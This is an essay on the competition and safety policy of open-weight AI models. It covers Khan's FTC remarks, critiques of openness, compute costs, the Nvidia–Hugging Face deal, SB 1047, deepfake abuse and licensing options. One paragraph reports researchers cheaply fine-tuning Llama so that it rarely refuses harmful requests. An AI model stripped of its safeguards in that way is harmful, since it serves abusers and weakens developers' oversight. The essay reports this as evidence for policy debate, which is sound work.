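Lina Khan made this argument as FTC chair in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), a July 25 speech to startup founders at the investment firm Y Combinator. Training a large model takes engineers, data and computing power that few startups can afford. A startup that downloads a finished model can spend its money on a product instead, and no supplier can suddenly raise the price of access. OpenAI was able to end Cursor's access to its models because Cursor did not have the weights.

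Her precedent was Linux, the free operating system that now runs the New York Stock Exchange. But she avoided calling AI models "open source", which in software means that anyone can read and change the code. Weights alone don't reveal how a developer produced them. Three months later the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source software, released a definition of open source AI that requires code and information about the training data as well as the weights, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) explain. Many models with open weights would not meet that definition.

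Khan also gave the founders three warnings. A company might use openness to attract developers and then close its models once developers depended on them. It might publish weights under license terms that stop anyone from competing with it. And criminals could use open models to clone voices for fraud or to make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent.

The FTC's technologists had published a similar assessment on July 10. They expected open models to increase competition and reduce costs, in passages that *Comments of Andy Jung, TechFreedom, At the FTC Open Commission Meeting* (Jung, 2024) quotes with approval. They noted that some open models run on a person's own device, which improves privacy, and warned that cheap models would also help spammers and scammers.

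The FTC removed the post in September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. The Trump administration's AI plan that year also encouraged companies to publish weights, so the deletion probably had more to do with Khan than with open weights.

### Why open models may not end the oligopoly

Narechania and Sitaraman share Khan's goals but think claims that open models will spread power "go too far". They give four reasons.

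The term "open" covers models ranging from those with published data and code to those with published weights and a restrictive license. Two days before Khan's speech, Meta released Llama 3.1 on terms that required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to request a separate license. The restriction therefore mainly affected companies that were already very large. A startup that later passed the limit could keep using Llama 3.1 but might need Meta's permission to use the next version.

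Publishing a model also leaves the chip and cloud markets as concentrated as before. Companies that build on open models still have to rent computers from the dominant firms, which can favor their own models or copy a successful product. Narechania and Sitaraman's example is DocumentDB, a database service that Amazon launched in 2019 to compete with the open-source MongoDB. The example is weaker than they suggest, because MongoDB's annual revenue grew from under $300 million to about $2 billion over the next six years.

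Finally, a dominant company can use openness to extend its power. Google gave away Android, which brought it millions of developers and left the world with two main mobile operating systems. Meta likewise gave away PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models. Academics who use it produce work that Meta can easily turn into products.

Linux appears on both sides of this argument. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that it never seriously challenged Windows on personal computers, while Khan was thinking of servers, where it succeeded. Linux made it much cheaper to start an internet company, but it also gave Amazon and Google a free foundation for their clouds.

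David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West reached a similar conclusion in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which *Nature* published in November 2024. They grant that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but argue that outsiders still lack the computing power, data and paid labor that large companies have. They also object that companies use the word "open" to seek lighter regulation, and that these companies profit from tools that unpaid contributors improve.

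*Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), includes some evidence for this view. In 2023 a reporter asked Microsoft why it would offer Meta's Llama, which competed with models from Microsoft's partner OpenAI. A spokesperson answered that giving developers a choice would help make Microsoft's cloud the first place they went for AI.

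These arguments show that open weights won't break up the industry, but not that the public would have been better off if Meta had kept Llama closed, which would have given Meta more control over the people who used it. The claim that openness entrenches a company is most convincing when its free model drives out smaller companies that have to charge for theirs. NTIA forecast that open weights would do little to change who builds the most advanced models but might increase competition among the applications built on them.

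Civil-rights groups made their support for open weights conditional on solving this problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and others told the agency that open models would bring competition only if developers could run them at the necessary scale, and that no rule required the big cloud companies to host them. This is a reason to combine open weights with the nondiscrimination rules that antimonopolists already want.

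### Running a trillion-parameter model

The memory an open model requires partly determines how much it reduces its users' dependence on large companies. Suppose a city wants to run a model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If each AI accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, the city needs at least 13 of them to hold the model (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5), plus some memory for the text the model is processing.

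Servers often hold eight accelerators each, so the city would probably use two servers, with 16 accelerators in total. Renting the accelerators around the clock at $3 an hour each would cost about $420,000 a year. Buying them at $20,000 each, which NTIA considered a modest estimate in 2024, would cost $320,000, not counting the rest of the servers, electricity and staff.

A city can afford this, but most families and small charities can't. Much of the money would also go to Nvidia or a large cloud company, as the critics predict. But with open weights, the city could move the model to another cloud if the first one raised its prices, or run it on its own servers, though it would still depend on the chipmaker. With a closed model, it would have to buy from the developer or a cloud company the developer had chosen.

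Smaller models come closer to Khan's hopes. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus needs only about 8 gigabytes at the same precision, which a good laptop can supply. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told NTIA that some models were already small enough to run on a phone without a cloud provider.

### Meta and the Chinese companies

Meta was the leading American publisher of open weights when Khan spoke. Mark Zuckerberg said that week that Meta could afford to give Llama away because selling access to models wasn't its business. In April 2026 Meta changed strategy and released Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) connects the change with an expensive effort to keep up with competitors.

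Khan had described a company that becomes dominant through openness and then closes its models, but Meta closed its best model without having become dominant. Muse Spark was its first new model in a year and still trailed competitors at coding, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta hasn't given up open weights altogether. The Hindustan Times reported that it published those of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August. Startups still face a risk close to the one Khan warned about, because they can keep the version of Llama they have, but Meta alone decides whether to release a better one.

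Developers who wanted newer open models could turn to Chinese companies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models. It found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. By September 2026, a wave of new Chinese models had divided Silicon Valley over how to respond, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

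This supports Khan's case in one respect. When Meta became less open, its users could switch to models that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had published for anyone to run. But these companies have commercial motives too. Alibaba owns a large cloud business, so it can profit from renting out the computers that run its free models, and in September 2025 it kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed. Americans who switched from Llama to a Chinese model still depended on a company's willingness to release its models.

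The gap between open and closed models also affects how much pressure the open ones exert. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. A year later, using a broader index of capabilities, it put the average gap at about three months. Because the methods differ, comparing the two estimates doesn't show exactly how the gap changed. A model can also match another on tests but be less reliable at ordinary work.

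If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, OpenAI can't charge a customer much for abilities that an open model will soon offer for the cost of running it. A company that needs the best coding model this week will still pay, but most customers can wait, so open weights probably restrain prices more than the early critics expected. A short gap also alarms people who worry about misuse, because a dangerous ability may become impossible to recall a few months after it first appears in a closed laboratory.

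### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face tests the critics' argument more directly. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* reports that Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for the company, which hosts more than 3 million models and has over 18 million users. The deal would give the largest seller of AI chips ownership of the platform developers use to avoid depending on the dominant model companies.

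Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 because it didn't want one dominant investor to influence its decisions. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had earlier called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". *The $13 billion Hugging Face deal would crown Nvidia king of AI*, a Bloomberg column in Business Standard, suggests that the higher price and other buyers' interest may have changed the company's mind.

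Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models. OpenAI and Google are developing their own chips, and if their closed models win the market, they may run them on those chips instead of Nvidia's. A company that downloads an open model chooses its own hardware and will often choose Nvidia's. Nvidia can therefore sincerely support competition among models even though it hopes to face much less competition in chips.

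Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would support all kinds of hardware and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models run fastest on its own chips. Pragya reported in *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* that Huang then resigned in November. His successor will have to decide what the promise means.

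Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department, which was already investigating whether Nvidia pressured its customers, has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry may not lead to a lawsuit, but the department could try to block the deal, as the FTC did with Arm, or seek a court order making Huang's promises binding on whoever runs Nvidia.

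Open weights offer some protection here. If Nvidia mistreated Hugging Face's users, they could copy the models to another site, which they could not do with closed models. Getting 18 million people to switch sites would be harder than copying the files. A competing site run by universities or a public agency would make the users' threat to leave more credible, and it would cost far less than training a frontier model.

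The companies that defend open weights in Washington also have a financial interest in the outcome. In July 2026, 25 companies signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models (Microsoft, 2026). Two of the signers, Microsoft and Nvidia, earn money from models that other companies give away, because Microsoft rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips. Someone who rejects licensing because OpenAI once asked for it should be equally suspicious of this letter.

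### Two progressive views of SB 1047

In 2024 California's SB 1047 divided progressives over how responsible a developer should remain for a model after publishing its weights. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to shut down the copies they controlled.

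Jung, a lawyer at the free-market think tank TechFreedom, said the bill would create an agency "to license open-weight AI models". The bill then included a new state office, but developers would have certified their compliance to the office rather than asked for its permission. Wiener removed the office from the bill about two weeks later.

Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that campaigns for guaranteed income and against monopoly power, cosponsored the bill. The group argued that lawmakers had waited too long to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. The bill would also have created CalCompute, the public cloud, so the group could support restraints on large developers and help for small ones by backing a single bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also urged Governor Newsom to sign it.

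Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, opposed the bill. He said he wanted AI legislation to protect workers and deal with deepfakes and inequality, but that this bill would be ineffective, punish entrepreneurs and small businesses, and damage California's spirit of innovation. He and seven other House Democrats asked Newsom to veto it. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs.

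The objection about small businesses was weak if taken literally, because none of them could spend $100 million on a single model, but many relied on free models from large companies. If Meta had decided that publishing a covered model was too legally risky, a startup with ten employees would have been unable to use it, even though the law did not apply to the startup. The effect would not have been immediate, since the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold.

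Meta's legal risk would have been real, because outsiders can remove a published model's safeguards. In a 2023 experiment, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to retrain a 70-billion-parameter Llama model so that it rarely refused harmful requests. A developer that knows this can't easily argue that it took care by teaching the model to refuse. Supporters of the bill could reply that a company shouldn't publish a model that could cause a catastrophe without its safeguards. Khanna and Economic Security Project Action therefore disagreed partly about how likely such a model was to exist.

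Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, had opposed it along with Meta. This fits poorly with the theory that closed laboratories wanted the law to suppress open competitors. Khanna has since come to favor stricter regulation, and by September 2026 he was calling for a ban on AI that improves itself.

### Deepfakes and copies nobody can recall

Nonconsensual sexual images are the clearest harm from open weights, and recognizing that harm doesn't require any prediction about superintelligence. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, published its weights in 2022. A year later the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks sexual abuse of children online, found that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Of the images it assessed, it judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal.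 It also found that offenders favored openly available software they could run on their own machines.

In August 2024, the company Runway removed its version of Stable Diffusion, one of the world's most popular image models, from Hugging Face. Other people still had copies and soon reposted them.

Open weights also make offenders harder to trace. The company behind a closed model can log requests and suspend accounts, but nobody keeps such a log when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer. NTIA identifies this loss of oversight as a drawback of letting people run models themselves, although the same privacy lets a hospital use a model without sending patients' records to OpenAI.

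Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who has described seeing a sexual deepfake of herself, sponsored the House version of the DEFIANCE Act in 2024. It would let victims sue people who make or share such images. The Senate passed its version that year and again in January 2026. The act would work best when the victim can identify the person responsible, such as a former boyfriend or classmate. It would do little about anonymous strangers, and it doesn't restrict the AI models used to make the images.

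Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent this abuse unless the company wants to prevent it. Around the beginning of 2026, people used xAI's Grok to make enormous numbers of sexualized pictures of real women. Grok ran on xAI's servers, so the company could have stopped this at once, but it introduced restrictions only after an international outcry. For someone who distrusts Elon Musk, the ability to recall a model is valuable mainly if a regulator can order him to use it.

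### Combining a license with open weights

An organization can favor both licensing and open weights. Accountable Tech helped write the *Zero Trust* framework, which would require proof before release, but in March 2024 it also joined a letter urging the government to protect openness in AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) cites that letter in its own defense of open models. The two positions conflict only if the government can't license a model with public weights, or if it tries to decide on the license after the weights are published.

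A regulator can license a closed model provisionally and suspend the license if a problem appears. Open weights can't be recalled once published, so a regulator can fully control them only before release. The law therefore has to either require approval before publication or exempt some models, even though their release can't be undone.

| Exemption | What developers could publish without approval | Main weakness |
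|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Models that took less than a set amount of computing to train | A smaller model can still be dangerous |
| Public or nonprofit developer | Models from universities, agencies and charities | Good intentions don't make a model safe |
| Use-level rule | Any model, though some uses would need permission | Criminals won't apply for permission |

A threshold based on training compute can miss a very large model. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and takes at least 13 accelerators to run, but it uses only about 32 billion of those parameters to process each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token. That is about 3 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act, so a law with that threshold would have let an American company publish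 the same model without review.

The European Union's AI Act uses a lower limit. It exempts open models from some of the documentation it requires for closed ones, unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Apertus and Kimi K2 both fall below that limit. The Act doesn't require developers to get a license before releasing a model, but it shows that a legislature can reward openness and still impose heavier duties on the largest open models.

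An exemption for public and nonprofit developers would suit people who mainly fear private power, and it would spare universities the cost of approval. But a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is just as dangerous when a university publishes it. Meta could also pay a friendly foundation to publish a model on its behalf. It would be better to exempt such developers from the fees and have the government pay for their tests. They would stay independent of commercial investors, and their models would still be tested for danger.

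Rules on how models are used interfere least with publishing them. Anyone could download a model, but a company would need approval before using it to rank emergency calls or diagnose cancer. Jung would go further and rely on the FTC's existing power to punish unfair and deceptive practices. Either approach can work against a business that regulators can find and that has something to lose. Neither would have stopped the users of the dark-web forum, and a penalty imposed after a deadly cyberattack would come too late to prevent the deaths.

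Narechania and Sitaraman also mention requiring licenses for users at the cloud or model layer, though they acknowledge that this could raise barriers to entry. Licensing would be nearly useless for a model that runs on a laptop, but it would work better for a trillion-parameter model because most people would have to rent the hardware. NTIA notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centers. This dependence on cloud companies disappoints antimonopolists, but it would give a regulator a place to enforce the rules. Enforcement through cloud companies would also make Amazon and Microsoft responsible for checking their competitors' customers, so the law would need to limit how they use the information.

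The standard for approving a model matters as much as who must seek approval. New America's Open Technology Institute (2024) asked the government to focus on marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people can already do with other tools. If three equally capable models are already available for download, refusing to let a university publish a fourth protects almost nobody. But the test can permit a series of small increases in risk that together are dangerous, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. A regulator could avoid this by also setting fixed limits, such as refusing approval for any model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

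Approval could also come in two stages. A developer would first offer the model through its own servers while outsiders looked for ways to misuse it, then apply some months later to publish the weights. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily in 2019, when it took nine months to release the full version of GPT-2. Two-stage approval would give the regulator evidence from real use while it could still block the release of the weights. But if open models trail closed ones by about three months, a six-month wait would put American open models well behind Chinese ones that faced no such rule.

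A company might also use the waiting period as an excuse never to release its weights. To prevent this, the government could offer subsidies or public computing time only to companies that make a binding promise to release the weights once the regulator approves. That would address Khan's warning about companies that start open and later restrict access, but only for companies that want the government's help.

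An American licensing rule cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model. The United States could forbid American cloud providers to host a model that failed the tests. If the model needed 13 accelerators to run, that ban would keep it away from most American businesses, but people with smaller models or their own hardware could ignore it. Protection against models the ban doesn't reach has to come from fixing vulnerable software, screening orders for dangerous biological materials and prosecuting people who misuse the models. The government can do all of this without deciding who may publish weights.
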